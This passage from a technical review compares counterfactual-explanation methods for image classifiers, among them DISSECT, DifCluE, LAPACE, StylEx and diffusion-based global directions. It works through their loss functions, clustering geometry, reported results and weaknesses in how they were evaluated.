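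The method needs no concept labels because the program chooses k, so the correct answer for each prediction is already available. The meaning of each route isn't set in advance, so a person has to look at the images afterwards and name the change. R also has to recognise each route across the whole dataset, which favours routes that each make the same kind of change to every image.

However, these losses do not guarantee that the routes differ in ways that affect the classifier's decision. The classifier loss requires each complete image to receive the requested probability, and R's loss requires only that the routes differ. Two routes could satisfy both losses if both added ink and one also tinted the skin. The cycle loss does little to prevent this, since the generator can remove the tint when it converts the image back.

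### Three experiments with known cues

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested DISSECT on data in which they knew some or all of the cues available to the classifier. The first dataset, 3D Shapes, contains 480,000 computer-drawn scenes that vary in the colours of the floor, wall and object, and in the object's size, shape and orientation. They trained a classifier to output "yes" if the object was red or the floor was cyan, and gave DISSECT two routes. From a scene with neither feature, one route turned the floor cyan and the other turned the object red. EPE-mod made the same change on both routes.

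DISSECT's results are less impressive in the reverse direction. If the object is red and the floor isn't cyan, only a new object colour can change the answer to "no". DISSECT turned the object orange on one route and violet on the other. Both changes are correct, and a second classifier can easily tell them apart, but they show the same dependence on the object's colour. When there are more routes than relevant properties, training the routes to be distinct produces variations on one property.

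For the second experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues created SynthDerm, a set of more than 2,600 artificial images of skin lesions on six base skin tones. A lesion counts as malignant if it is asymmetrical, has a jagged border, has two colours or is too large to fit in a 40 × 40 pixel square. Surgical markings are not part of this definition but appear more often beside malignant lesions, so they are a spurious attribute that a classifier could learn. DISSECT had five routes, which they identified as colour, diameter, asymmetry, border, and a combination of surgical markings and colour.

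The fifth route would alert a developer to the ink, but because the colour changes too, it can't show that ink alone affects the decision. The scores for individual routes can't show this either, since all five produced the intended decision in 97 to 98 per cent of cases. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected similar scores because of the symmetric design of their experiments. The classifier loss would also tend to equalise the scores, since it trains every route to reach the requested probability. A route could reach that target using a cue with little influence, by exaggerating the cue or changing another one with it.

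In the third experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a smile classifier on CelebA photographs selected so that every smiling person had blond hair or bangs (a fringe), and everyone else had dark hair and no bangs. With two routes, DISSECT mainly turned the hair blond on one and tried to add bangs on the other, while EPE-mod did not separate the two biases. The smile also predicts the label in these photographs, so the classifier may have used three cues while the generator had only two routes.

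To measure distinctness, they trained the second classifier only after the generator was finished. The table also gives this classifier's recall, the share of a route's changes that it assigned to that route. "Intended decision" is the explained classifier's accuracy on the generated images, with the class each image was meant to have as its correct label.

| Dataset | Method | Distinctness accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Intended decision (%) | FID |
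|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | EPE-mod | 45.3 | 30.3 | 99.7 | – |
| 3D Shapes | DISSECT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | – |
| SynthDerm | EPE-mod | 85.1 | 0.7 | 95.3 | 24.3 |
| SynthDerm | DISSECT | 96.0 | 74.6 | 97.8 | 27.5 |
| CelebA | EPE-mod | 18.7 | 15.2 | 99.5 | 13.3 |
| CelebA | DISSECT | 95.0 | 96.1 | 99.2 | 11.1 |

On CelebA, EPE-mod's 18.7 per cent is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two routes. The second classifier can apparently also assign an image to neither route, and it usually did. When it assigned a route, it was right 50.0 per cent of the time, the rate expected if the two routes were indistinguishable. EPE-mod's images almost always produced the intended decision, so the flip rate alone would not have revealed the collapse.

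Accuracy is misleading for SynthDerm because a classifier that almost never predicts any route can still score well by being right about most of the routes that did not produce a given image. EPE-mod's accuracy was 85.1 per cent, and another baseline got the same figure with a recall of zero. Recall is a better comparison, at 74.6 per cent for DISSECT and 0.7 per cent for EPE-mod. DISSECT's recall also suggests that its five routes overlap more than its accuracy of 96.0 per cent implies.

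The comparison of distinctness favours DISSECT because training with R rewards almost exactly what the second classifier measures. The stronger evidence is that the routes in 3D Shapes and CelebA matched cues the researchers had planted, though DISSECT had no labels for them, and that the added loss did little harm elsewhere. DISSECT's FID was better than EPE-mod's on CelebA and worse on SynthDerm. Its counterfactuals were less stable than EPE-mod's on both datasets. When the researchers added slight random noise to a face, the mean squared difference between the resulting counterfactuals was 0.567 for DISSECT and 0.446 for EPE-mod.

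### How much weight to put on distinctness

Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied the weight given to R's loss on CelebA and kept the other weights fixed. Distinctness accuracy rose from 18.7 per cent at a weight of 0 to 36.1 at 0.01, 82.3 at 0.1 and 96.0 at 1. At weights between 0 and 2, at least 98 per cent of the images still produced the intended decision.

At a weight of 10, distinctness accuracy was still 96.0 per cent, but only 52.1 per cent of the images produced the intended decision. A classifier trained to separate the images from real photographs was right 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent at a weight of 2. The generator was making changes that R could recognise but that were neither realistic nor useful for explaining the decision. Similarly, one VAE baseline achieved perfect distinctness on 3D Shapes but had almost no effect on the classifier being explained.

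The right weight also varies between datasets. The 3D Shapes experiment used 10, the value that ruined the CelebA images. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried a few values and chose one by inspecting the images and loss curves after 30,000 training batches. A developer who did the same with an unfamiliar classifier could judge whether the images looked good, but would have no known cues to check the routes against.

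### What training fixes in advance

A generator's routes apply only to the classifier it was trained on. *TensorFlow Implementation of DISSECT*, the code released with the method, trains the classifier first if there isn't one already, sorts its predicted probabilities into bins and then trains the generator. Suppose a developer finds that a melanoma classifier uses ink, retrains it on better data and wants to check whether it still does. The old generator learned to change the old classifier's decisions, so the developer has to train a new generator. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists the burden of training a GAN for each classifier among the main drawbacks of StylEx, and DISSECT has the same drawback. Training and evaluating all the models in the three experiments, including the baselines, took about 1,000 hours on a mixture of Nvidia graphics processors.

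Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not guarantee that DISSECT will find all of a classifier's biases, or that every route will have a recognisable meaning. If DISSECT produces no ink route, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores ink. The researchers recommend using the method alongside other checks, such as model cards, which document how developers evaluated a model. They chose the names for the routes and left it to later studies to test whether other people would see the same attributes.

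The number of routes is also fixed before training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used five for SynthDerm, which has four signs of malignancy and one spurious attribute, and two for each of the other datasets, which have two colours or two planted biases. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the right number. With too few routes, some cues must share a route or be left out, and with too many, the generator may produce pairs like the orange and violet objects. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest ranking the routes by their individual scores so that users can focus on the informative ones, but on SynthDerm those scores were nearly equal. Changing the number of routes requires training the generator again, whereas DifCluE can change the number of counterfactuals without retraining, as Jain and colleagues point out.

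## Clustering the latent codes of a class

DifCluE avoids retraining because it treats the modes of a class as groups already in the data. If malignant lesions fall into a group with jagged borders and a group with ink, it can find the two groups once and then edit any benign lesion towards each. The autoencoder doesn't depend on the number of groups, so a developer who wants five counterfactuals instead of two can rerun the clustering on the same latent codes, which takes far less computation than training a generator. But the new clusters won't necessarily include the old two, so the developer has to examine all five.

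### Where a moving code changes cluster

DifCluE uses k-means, which divides a set of codes into k clusters. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared distances from the codes to the centres of their clusters. The user chooses k and the starting centres. The algorithm assigns every code to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its codes, and repeats both steps until no code changes cluster.

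Four malignant lesions from the two-dimensional example have codes (3, 0), (5, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 5), where the first number is roughness and the second is ink. If k is 2, the starting centres might be (3, 0) and (5, 0), both in the jagged group. Only (5, 0) is closer to the second centre, so the first centre moves to the average of the other three codes, about (1, 2.7). The code (3, 0) is now closer to the second centre, so it changes cluster. The centres move to (0, 4) and (4, 0), and another round changes nothing. The algorithm can stop at an arrangement that isn't the best one, so people often run it from several starting points.

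These two centres are the malignant modes of the earlier example, and the average benign code gives a third centre at (0, 0). The centres determine how far a code has to move before it changes cluster. Let s be the centre of the cluster where the code z starts, and t the centre of the target cluster. Moving z parallel to the line from s to t gives

z(α) = z + α(t − s),

where α = 1 is a step as long as the distance between the centres. The code reaches the boundary when it is equally far from both centres:

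|z(α) − s|² = |z(α) − t|².

Multiplying out both sides cancels the term |z(α)|² and leaves

z(α)·(t − s) = (|t|² − |s|²)/2.

Substituting for z(α) and solving for the step gives

α* = [(|t|² − |s|²)/2 − z·(t − s)] / |t − s|².

For a code that starts exactly at s, the numerator equals |t − s|²/2, so α* is 1/2. From (0, 0) towards (4, 0), α* is 8/16, and the code switches clusters at (2, 0), halfway between the centres. For the lesion at (0.2, 0), α* is (8 − 0.8)/16 = 0.45, because the lesion starts slightly closer to the jagged cluster.

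*Counterfactual Explanations for k-Means and Gaussian Clustering* (Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues, 2025) uses this boundary to explain why an item belongs to one cluster and not another. The counterfactual is the nearest point that would belong to the target cluster. For k-means, the shortest path to it runs parallel to the line between the two cluster centres, and a formula gives the point directly, even if some features have to stay fixed. The formula took less than a millisecond per counterfactual, while DiCE took between 0.04 and 0.71 seconds on the same task and usually moved the item further.

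A code on the boundary is no more typical of the target cluster than of the one it is leaving. Vardakas and colleagues divided small images of handwritten digits into ten clusters and moved a zero towards a cluster that consisted mostly of twos. At the boundary the picture was a blend of the two digits, and it became a clear two only further in. They control the extra distance with a plausibility factor ε, which changes the condition to

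|z − s|² = |z − t|² + ε|t − s|².

A code that starts at s then needs a step of (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.5, the benign lesion at (0, 0) moves three quarters of the way and reaches (3, 0), the nearest jagged code that satisfies the earlier plausibility condition.

The halfway rule also doesn't account for how common each cluster is. Vardakas and colleagues extend their method to Gaussian clusters, where the boundary depends on each cluster's size and spread. If benign lesions outnumbered jagged ones nine to one, and both clusters had a variance of 1 in every direction, a code moving from (0, 0) would change cluster at a roughness of about 2.5 instead of 2.

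Moving to another cluster may not change the classifier's decision. The classifier in the lesion example outputs "malignant" when roughness and ink add up to more than 2. On the path to (4, 0), this threshold happens to coincide with the k-means boundary. If the threshold were 3, a lesion at (2.5, 0) would be in the jagged cluster, but the classifier would still label it benign.

### From clusters to edited photographs

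Jain and colleagues apply clustering to the codes of a diffusion autoencoder, which turns each image into a semantic code z_sem and a noise code. They run k-means on the semantic codes, then train a linear classifier to predict each image's cluster from its semantic code. The trained classifier has a weight vector w_j for each cluster j. To edit an image, DifCluE computes

z′ = z_sem + α·w_j

and decodes z′ together with the image's original noise code. The adjustable number α sets the size of the change, and repeating the calculation for each j gives one counterfactual per cluster.

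The editing step follows Preechakul and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers on labelled attributes and moved semantic codes along the weight vectors. They could change a smile while leaving the rest of the face mostly unchanged. Their classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.925 for 40 facial attributes. AUROC is the probability that an image with an attribute scores higher than one without it, and guessing would give 0.5. The semantic code therefore contains usable directions for many attributes. DifCluE replaces the attribute labels with cluster labels, so it finds those directions only if the clusters match the attributes.

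The weight vector usually differs from the line between two centres. The line connects the averages of the clusters, whereas the weights show which combination of coordinates separates the clusters best. For two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

Σ⁻¹(t − s).

If the clusters are equally spread out in every direction, the weight vector is parallel to the line. Suppose instead that roughness and ink each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 within both the benign and the jagged cluster. Moving along the line from (0, 0) to (4, 0) only increases roughness, but the weight vector is proportional to (2, −1), so moving along it also reduces ink. This is because, among lesions of equal roughness, those with less ink are more likely to belong to the jagged cluster. A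 code that follows the weight vector from (0, 0) crosses the k-means boundary at (2, −1), where the amount of ink is negative.

Preechakul and colleagues rescale each coordinate of the codes to a mean of zero and a variance of one before training their classifiers. In this example, if the two clusters are the same size, rescaling reduces the side effect to one unit of ink for every ten of roughness. Jain and colleagues do not say whether they rescale the codes.

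It is also unclear from their description which images the linear classifier is trained on, and this could matter more. If it only separates the two malignant clusters, its weights point from one to the other, and the jagged direction is (1, −1). A benign lesion at (0, 0) that moves in this direction gains roughness and loses the same amount of ink, so the sum stays at zero and the decision never flips. Including benign images as a third group would solve this, though the jagged direction would still tend to remove some ink, because a lack of ink also distinguishes jagged lesions from inked ones.

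DifCluE has no stated rule for choosing α. On GitHub, someone asked where the diffusion autoencoder's code gets its step of 0.3 × √512, or about 6.8, along a weight vector of length one. A rescaled code of 512 numbers typically has a length of about √512, so the step is roughly 30 per cent of the code's length. This calculation does not use the point where an image changes cluster or a classifier changes its decision.

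Keeping the original noise code preserves detail, but it can also preserve details that should change. Lu (2024) points out in *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation* that the semantic encoder of a diffusion autoencoder leaves out backgrounds and fine details, which exist only in the noise code and are hard to edit. If a thin pen mark beside a lesion is among these details, clustering the semantic codes can't find a group of images with ink. Lu also notes that a single semantic code mixes several levels of detail, which makes it hard to find a direction that changes only one attribute.

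### A test with merged attributes

Jain and colleagues tested whether the clusters match known kinds of face by using planted modes, which the experimenter can identify because they come from merging two labelled groups into one class. They gave CelebA faces with blond hair and faces with bangs the same label, encoded them and divided the codes into two clusters. They then generated two counterfactuals for each face that had neither attribute. If the clusters matched the planted modes, one counterfactual should have blond hair and the other bangs.

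A separate network, trained to recognise CelebA's 40 attributes, judged the results. Its own F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.81 for blond hair to 0.94 for smiling. Jain and colleagues repeated the test with three other pairs and also ran DISSECT on all four. For those three pairs, the shares of counterfactuals that gained the attribute were:

| Merged pair | Attribute gained | DifCluE | DISSECT |
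|---|---|---|---|
| Young and smiling | Young | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Young and smiling | Smiling | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Attractive and eyeglasses | Attractive | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Attractive and eyeglasses | Eyeglasses | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Mouth slightly open and heavy make-up | Mouth slightly open | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Mouth slightly open and heavy make-up | Heavy make-up | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Jain and colleagues report that DifCluE also did better on blond hair and bangs. They summarise the results as 83 per cent for DifCluE and 53 per cent for DISSECT, but do not make clear whether these figures cover that pair or all four. The six rates in the table average 81 per cent for DifCluE and 58 per cent for DISSECT.

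DifCluE's lead of 16 to 36 points is large, but these rates measure only how often the expected attribute appeared, not how often the other one appeared with it. If both edits made every face young and smiling, both rates would be 100 per cent, although the method would have failed to separate the modes. A fuller table would give, for each cluster, how often its counterfactuals gained each attribute. The rates also depend on α, whose value Jain and colleagues do not report, since a larger step will usually convert more faces.

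The comparison with DISSECT is also difficult to interpret because DISSECT is meant to show what the classifier it explains relies on, which may not be everything that the training labels contain. If a classifier for "young or smiling" relies mostly on smiles, DISSECT should rarely make faces younger, and a low rate for "young" would be the correct result.

The test also gave the clustering an advantage by setting k to two, the number of modes planted in each class. A developer wouldn't know this number, so choosing k would be as uncertain as choosing the number of DISSECT's routes. If k is too large, the clustering can split one real mode in half.

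Facial attributes also overlap, but k-means puts each face in exactly one cluster. Suppose a third group of malignant lesions, as large as each of the others, has both jagged borders and ink and lies at (4, 4). With k = 2, the best clustering merges this group with one of the others. If it joins the jagged lesions, the centres are (4, 2) and (0, 4), so the "jagged" centre now includes half the usual amount of ink. If it joins the inked lesions, the centres are (4, 0) and (2, 4). Both clusterings score equally well on the k-means criterion, so the result depends on the starting centres. Faces that are both young and smiling could have the same effect.

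Some overlaps involve attributes outside the merged pair. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a CelebA classifier for blond hair, a label that is correlated with heavy make-up and attractiveness and negatively correlated with being male. A cluster of mostly blond faces may therefore differ from the other faces in all these attributes, and its direction could change them together. The result would still pass the test as long as the hair turned blond.

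Jain and colleagues do not report a comparison with a random split of the merged class or with random directions in latent space, so it's unclear how much of the 81 per cent comes from k-means having found the right groups. If the class were split in half at random, both centres would lie close to the class average, and moving a face towards either would tend to add something of both attributes. With a large enough step, many faces might become young and smiling even though the halves did not correspond to modes.

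They describe the method as giving insight into "the decision-making process of the model", but the procedure has no separate classifier to explain. The linear classifier learns to predict clusters, and the attribute network only evaluates the finished images. The test is therefore evidence that clustering can partly recover groups that somebody merged. To explain a particular classifier, one would at least have to run each counterfactual through it and check that its decision changes.

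### Scores taken from different experiments

Jain and colleagues also compare the two methods on the measures that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used for DISSECT. These include substitutability, which is how well a new classifier trained only on generated images performs on real ones, and importance, which is whether a larger requested change produces a higher classification score. The table's last column gives the scores that Ghandeharioun and colleagues reported in their own CelebA experiment.

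| Measure | DifCluE | DISSECT, reported by Jain and colleagues | DISSECT, reported by Ghandeharioun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 9.26 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Distinctness accuracy (%) | 93 | 95 | 95.0 |
| Distinctness recall (%) | 96.3 | 96 | 96.1 |
| Substitutability accuracy (%) | 88.1 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Substitutability precision (%) | 90.4 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Substitutability recall (%) | 86.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
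| Importance, correlation | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Importance, mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

DifCluE has the better FID and a slightly higher correlation. DISSECT has better scores on all three substitutability measures and about half the mean squared error of DifCluE. The distinctness results are close, with higher accuracy for DISSECT and marginally higher recall for DifCluE. None of these measures shows an advantage comparable to the one in the merged-attribute test.

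The two DISSECT columns are almost identical, which suggests that Jain and colleagues copied the figures instead of rerunning DISSECT for these measures. Ghandeharioun and colleagues obtained the original figures with their biased smile classifier, while DifCluE's scores come from a class that merges blond hair and bangs. So the importance scores measure changes in the outputs of two different classifiers, and the substitutability scores come from different classification tasks. The FID scores may also reflect different sets of images. Small differences in this table are therefore weak evidence for either method.

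### Learning the clusters during training

DifCluE looks for clusters in a latent space that was not trained to form them. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the clusters into the generative model's training, and trains the model on the explained classifier's predictions rather than the true labels.

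An ordinary VAE pulls all its codes towards a single Gaussian. Their model, the L-GMVAE, gives each class several Gaussians, or components. For a class y with a set of components C_y, it assumes that an item arises in three steps:

1. Choose a component c from C_y, with equal probability for each.
2. Draw a code z from a Gaussian with mean μ_c and variance σ_c².
3. Decode z into an item x.

The encoder takes x and its predicted class, estimates which component x belongs to, and then produces a code. The loss has a reconstruction term, as in any VAE, and two terms for the clusters. One encourages the encoder to use all of a class's components by penalising it for using some more than others. The other keeps each code close to its component's Gaussian and moves that Gaussian to fit its codes. The means μ_c then act as cluster centres, and the decoder can turn each one into a typical member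 of the class.

To make counterfactuals, the accompanying method, LAPACE, encodes an item as z_x and moves in a straight line towards every centre of the wanted class:

z_τ = (1 − τ)z_x + τμ_c, with τ going from 0 to 1.

LAPACE decodes points along each line and uses the classifier being explained to check which of them receive the wanted decision. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients, so it also works for models such as random forests. Jiang and colleagues evaluate three points on each line. The "first" is where the decision flips, the "last" is the centre, and the "middle" is halfway between them in latent space.

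They illustrate the method by turning a handwritten 5 into a 7. Their model has three components per digit for different ways of writing it, and one of the sevens has a dash through its stem. From a τ of roughly 0.7, a classifier would be more likely to call the points on the lines a 7. They can remove the dash by penalising bright pixels where it would appear. They trained the model for this illustration on the true digit labels, so the example shows varied sevens but doesn't explain any classifier's decisions.

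The main experiments use four tabular datasets, on credit applications, wine quality, income and reoffending, with a random forest and a neural network for each. Every class has five components. All the decoded centres received the intended decision. Jiang and colleagues measured diversity by the average distance between the counterfactuals for one item. LAPACE's counterfactuals were more diverse than those of DiCE and another method, DRCE, on the income and reoffending data, which mix numbers with categories, but less diverse on the credit and wine data, which contain only numbers.

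LAPACE had the best plausibility on every dataset. Jiang and colleagues measured plausibility by comparing how densely real data surround a counterfactual with how densely they surround its neighbours. The result is consistent with LAPACE's lower diversity on numerical data, since DiCE has no plausibility term and can spread its counterfactuals into regions with few real cases. LAPACE's generative model was weaker on data with many categories. A random forest trained on its synthetic income data was 81.1 per cent accurate, compared with 93.8 per cent for one trained on real data. On the credit and wine data, the loss in accuracy was under three percentage points.

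Jiang and colleagues also tested how robust the counterfactuals are to changes in the classifier or the input. They retrained each classifier 20 times on different selections of the data, and the retrained classifiers always gave the centres the wanted decision. The first points on the lines were less robust because they lie close to the original decision boundary. Small changes to the input don't affect the last point on each line, because every item in a class has the same set of final counterfactuals.

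That stability has a cost for someone who wants an explanation of one photograph. The distance between a code and the centre shrinks in every coordinate as τ grows:

z_τ − μ_c = (1 − τ)(z_x − μ_c).

Suppose a third number in each lesion's code records skin tone, and is 3 for one patient and 0 at the jagged centre. At τ = 0.75 the border is much rougher, but the skin tone has also fallen to 0.75, so a viewer could conclude that skin tone contributed to the decision. DifCluE adds the same vector to every code, so the patient's skin tone would stay at 3 unless the vector had a component for it. Earlier points on LAPACE's lines preserve more of the original, and Jiang and colleagues leave the user to choose between a result closer to the original and one that is more typical and robust.

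The L-GMVAE learns from the classifier's predictions, so it is tied more closely to the explained classifier than DifCluE is. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate L-GMVAE for every combination of dataset and classifier, and fixed the number of components beforehand. The model therefore needs retraining in the same cases as DISSECT's generator, and lacks DifCluE's main convenience.

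## Finding directions that work across a whole dataset

To measure how often ink affects a melanoma classifier's decisions, a developer could find one concept direction for ink, add it to the latent code of every benign lesion image and count the decisions that change. Every image gets the same edit, so the developer doesn't have to sort thousands of unrelated counterfactuals. A dozen before-and-after pairs should show what the direction does, and the share of decisions that change across the dataset describes the classifier as a whole. DifCluE's cluster directions also apply to every image, but Jain and colleagues derive them from groups of images and don't test them on a separate classifier. The methods in this section use the classifier being explained to decide which directions matter.

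### Directions of large visual change

Early work looked for directions in ready-made GANs without using labels or a classifier. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, worked mainly with StyleGAN, which first converts its random code into a second code w of 512 numbers. They drew many random codes, computed w for each and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the results. PCA finds the direction along which the codes vary most, then the perpendicular direction with most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, an edit is

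w′ = w + Vx,

where each number in x sets how far to move along one direction. A person then looks at the results and names the useful directions.

The leading components mattered much more than random directions. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight and randomised the other 504, pictures of a cat kept roughly the same pose and camera angle while its appearance changed, whereas fixing eight random directions preserved almost nothing. In a model of faces, the largest component controlled apparent gender, and the next one mixed gender with head rotation. Applying that second component to only the first three layers of the generator gave a purer rotation. Other mixtures remained, such as an edit that made a car sportier but also put it on an open road. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) replaces PCA with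 a method that looks for statistically independent directions, and reports that its edits were better disentangled.

SeFa, which Shen and Zhou introduced in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020), computes its directions from the generator's weights, without a sample of codes. If the generator first multiplies the code by a matrix A, adding a step n to the code changes the result by An. SeFa uses the unit vectors n that make ‖An‖² largest, which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues.

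Both methods look for large changes, which may be irrelevant to a classifier. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of benign lesions at (0, 0), jagged lesions at (4, 0) and inked lesions at (0, 4). The variance is 5.3 along the diagonal (1, −1) and 1.8 along (1, 1), so PCA puts (1, −1) first. Moving along it makes the border rougher and removes the same amount of ink. The picture changes a lot, but the score stays the same because the classifier in the lesion example adds roughness and ink together.

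### StylEx

StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style*, uses the classifier both to train a StyleGAN and to choose among the resulting directions. An encoder turns a photograph x into a code, and the generator tries to rebuild the photograph from that code and the classifier's output C(x). Besides the usual GAN and reconstruction losses, training minimises

L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)],

which is zero when the classifier gives the rebuilt image x′ the same probabilities as the original. If ink affects the decision and the generator leaves it out, the probabilities change and the loss rises. The generator therefore has a reason to reproduce small details that the classifier uses.

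StyleGAN converts the code into a longer list of style coordinates, which control its layers. Earlier research had found that a single style coordinate often controls a single visible attribute, so StylEx tests them one by one, using a procedure called AttFind:

1. Collect images that the classifier does not assign to the target class.
2. Raise and lower each coordinate on each image, and record the change in the target class's score.
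3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. Ignore any coordinate that increases the average score in both directions.
4. Remove the images on which the selected change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

Step 4 encourages variety because a coordinate that affects only the removed images no longer contributes anything. The search stops when it has found enough attributes or runs out of images.

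The researchers tested StylEx on classifiers for cats and dogs, species of wild cat, perceived gender, perceived age, sick and healthy leaves, retinal scans and 200 species of bird. For six of these classifiers, they measured how many of 1,000 images switched label when they changed up to ten attributes. The comparison method in the last column uses an ordinary StyleGAN and selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the two labels.

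| Classifier | StylEx (%) | StylEx without the classifier in training (%) | Ordinary StyleGAN, coordinates selected by label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2 | 82.7 | 14.3 |
| Perceived age | 93.9 | 93.0 | 16.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0 | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| Wild cats | 66.7 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Leaves | 91.2 | 58.2 | 14.6 |
| Retinal scans | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For faces, testing the coordinates on the classifier accounts for almost all of the improvement, and training with the classifier adds less than one point. For retinal scans, the improvement depends on training with the classifier, because without it the generator produced only healthy retinas, and no direction in its latent space could show signs of disease. A ready-made generator may therefore fail to reveal a fault as small as a pen mark.

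Ten attributes were far too few for cats and dogs, where it took 40 to flip 94 per cent of the images. The percentages also count images flipped by changing several attributes together, so a high percentage doesn't mean that any one attribute can flip most images. For one sick leaf, three changes together flipped the decision, although each had only a small effect by itself.

In the first part of the user study, participants watched two animations of one attribute, then had to pick out the same attribute from two further animations. They chose correctly 92 to 98 per cent of the time for StylEx's top six attributes and 65 to 91 per cent for those from the ordinary StyleGAN, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the second part, other participants described a change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier. The descriptions had a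 word in common for all but one of StylEx's attributes, but for fewer than half of the ordinary StyleGAN's.

So people can recognise a StylEx direction after seeing a few examples, which is necessary if they are to inspect it only once. The study didn't test whether they could then predict the classifier's decisions or notice a bias, which most participants in Singla and colleagues' smile experiment failed to do.

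StylEx requires training a GAN for every classifier. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* that finding the influential coordinates for a particular image also takes time, because StylEx has to probe the classifier again.

### Directions from one photograph

*Global Counterfactual Directions* uses a diffusion autoencoder trained without the classifier and needs only the classifier's outputs, so it would suit a model that a company offers only through an online service. The method starts from one photograph x, keeps its noise code fixed and draws random semantic codes from a ball around the photograph's semantic code z. It decodes each of these into an image x̃ and records the classifier's score f(x̃) for the original class and the perceptual distance s(x, x̃) between the two images. A small network, the proxy,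 learns to predict both numbers from the semantic code. The proxy is differentiable, so it can supply the gradients that the hidden classifier does not.

A good counterfactual has a low value of

L = f(x̃) + λs(x, x̃).

The gradient of the proxy's estimate of L at z gives the g-direction, and moving the code against this gradient reduces L fastest. The h-directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives

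Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ.

Its eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, and L curves most along those with the largest eigenvalues (ignoring sign). To explain a new photograph, the method moves the photograph's code along one of these directions, trying 128 step sizes, and keeps the image with the lowest L.

Finding a g-direction from one photograph takes a lot of computation. In most trials, the direction stopped improving after about 8,000 decoded variations of the photograph. Each variation takes 250 denoising steps, so the search needs about two million passes through the autoencoder's network before the first explanation. Trying all 128 step sizes on a new image takes another 32,000 passes, though a graphics processor can run many of them in parallel.

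The lesion example shows why it helps to have more than the g-direction. If the score is roughness plus ink, its gradient is (1, 1), and the edit adds both properties in equal amounts. This edit would flip any benign lesion, but a viewer couldn't tell from it whether ink alone could do so. The h-directions have a different weakness. The perceptual distance is at its minimum of zero at the original photograph, so it contributes nothing to the exact gradient there, but it can still contribute to the Hessian. An h-direction may therefore be prominent because the picture changes quickly along it, whatever its effect on the classifier.

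A single g-direction flipped 96.0 to 97.5 per cent of images in four tests on smiling and age. On chest X-rays, it flipped 89 to 91 per cent for three findings, but only 78.3 per cent for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and 74.7 per cent for lung lesions. The source photograph made little difference to the flip rate, which averaged 96.4 per cent across five photographs for the age classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. However, the resulting pictures differed noticeably between source photographs, especially around the eyes and chin.

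The h-directions flipped fewer images than the g-directions in most cases. The best three for smiling flipped 91.4, 78.1 and 72.7 per cent. Twelve others together flipped 94.1 per cent, but only because the researchers picked the best of the twelve results for each face. For atelectasis, however, the best h-direction flipped 99.2 per cent of images, far more than the g-direction did.

The researchers measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between two counterfactuals for the same photograph. On high-resolution faces, this distance was 0.320 for smiling and 0.315 for age when both counterfactuals came from h-directions. The pictures for smiling change the cheeks and mouth in different ways, so they may be variations of one attribute, like DISSECT's orange and violet objects. The pictures for age differ in skin tone, eyes and type of glasses, so a developer would learn more from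 them.

One of the supplementary experiments raises doubts about the flip rate. The researchers used an autoencoder trained on faces to edit photographs of objects, and flipped 88 per cent of banjos to "acoustic guitar" and 91 per cent of military uniforms to "pajama". They take this as evidence that the method works even when the autoencoder's training data doesn't match the images. But a decoder trained on faces is unlikely to produce a convincing guitar, so many of these flips may come from changes that no person would recognise as guitar-like.

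The researchers also provide a heatmap to separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones. They decode m images along the path from the original x to an edited version x′ that the classifier scores near zero, and give pixel i the value

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/(m − 1) × Σₖ [f(xᵏ⁺¹) − f(xᵏ)]/(xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ).

In one smiling face, the heatmap emphasised the teeth and the tip of the nose and mostly ignored changes to the eyes and a hair clip. But the formula is flawed because it attributes the whole change in score to each pixel, even though all the pixels change at once. For a pixel that changes by the same amount at every step, the formula reduces to f(x) − f(x′), regardless of where the pixel is or whether the classifier uses it. The brightness of an area therefore depends partly on how unevenly its pixels changed along the path.

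### Ranking a dictionary of directions

The (1, 1) example shows why Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) object to single directions in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. For the earlier blond-hair classifier, the direction that leads straight across the decision boundary changes hair colour, make-up and apparent gender together. Their method, Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), takes one direction at a time from a fixed collection called a dictionary.

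DiDAE uses a vision foundation model, a large general-purpose network such as CLIP, as its encoder. The encoder stays unchanged, and a diffusion decoder learns to turn its codes back into images. The dictionary describes a code as

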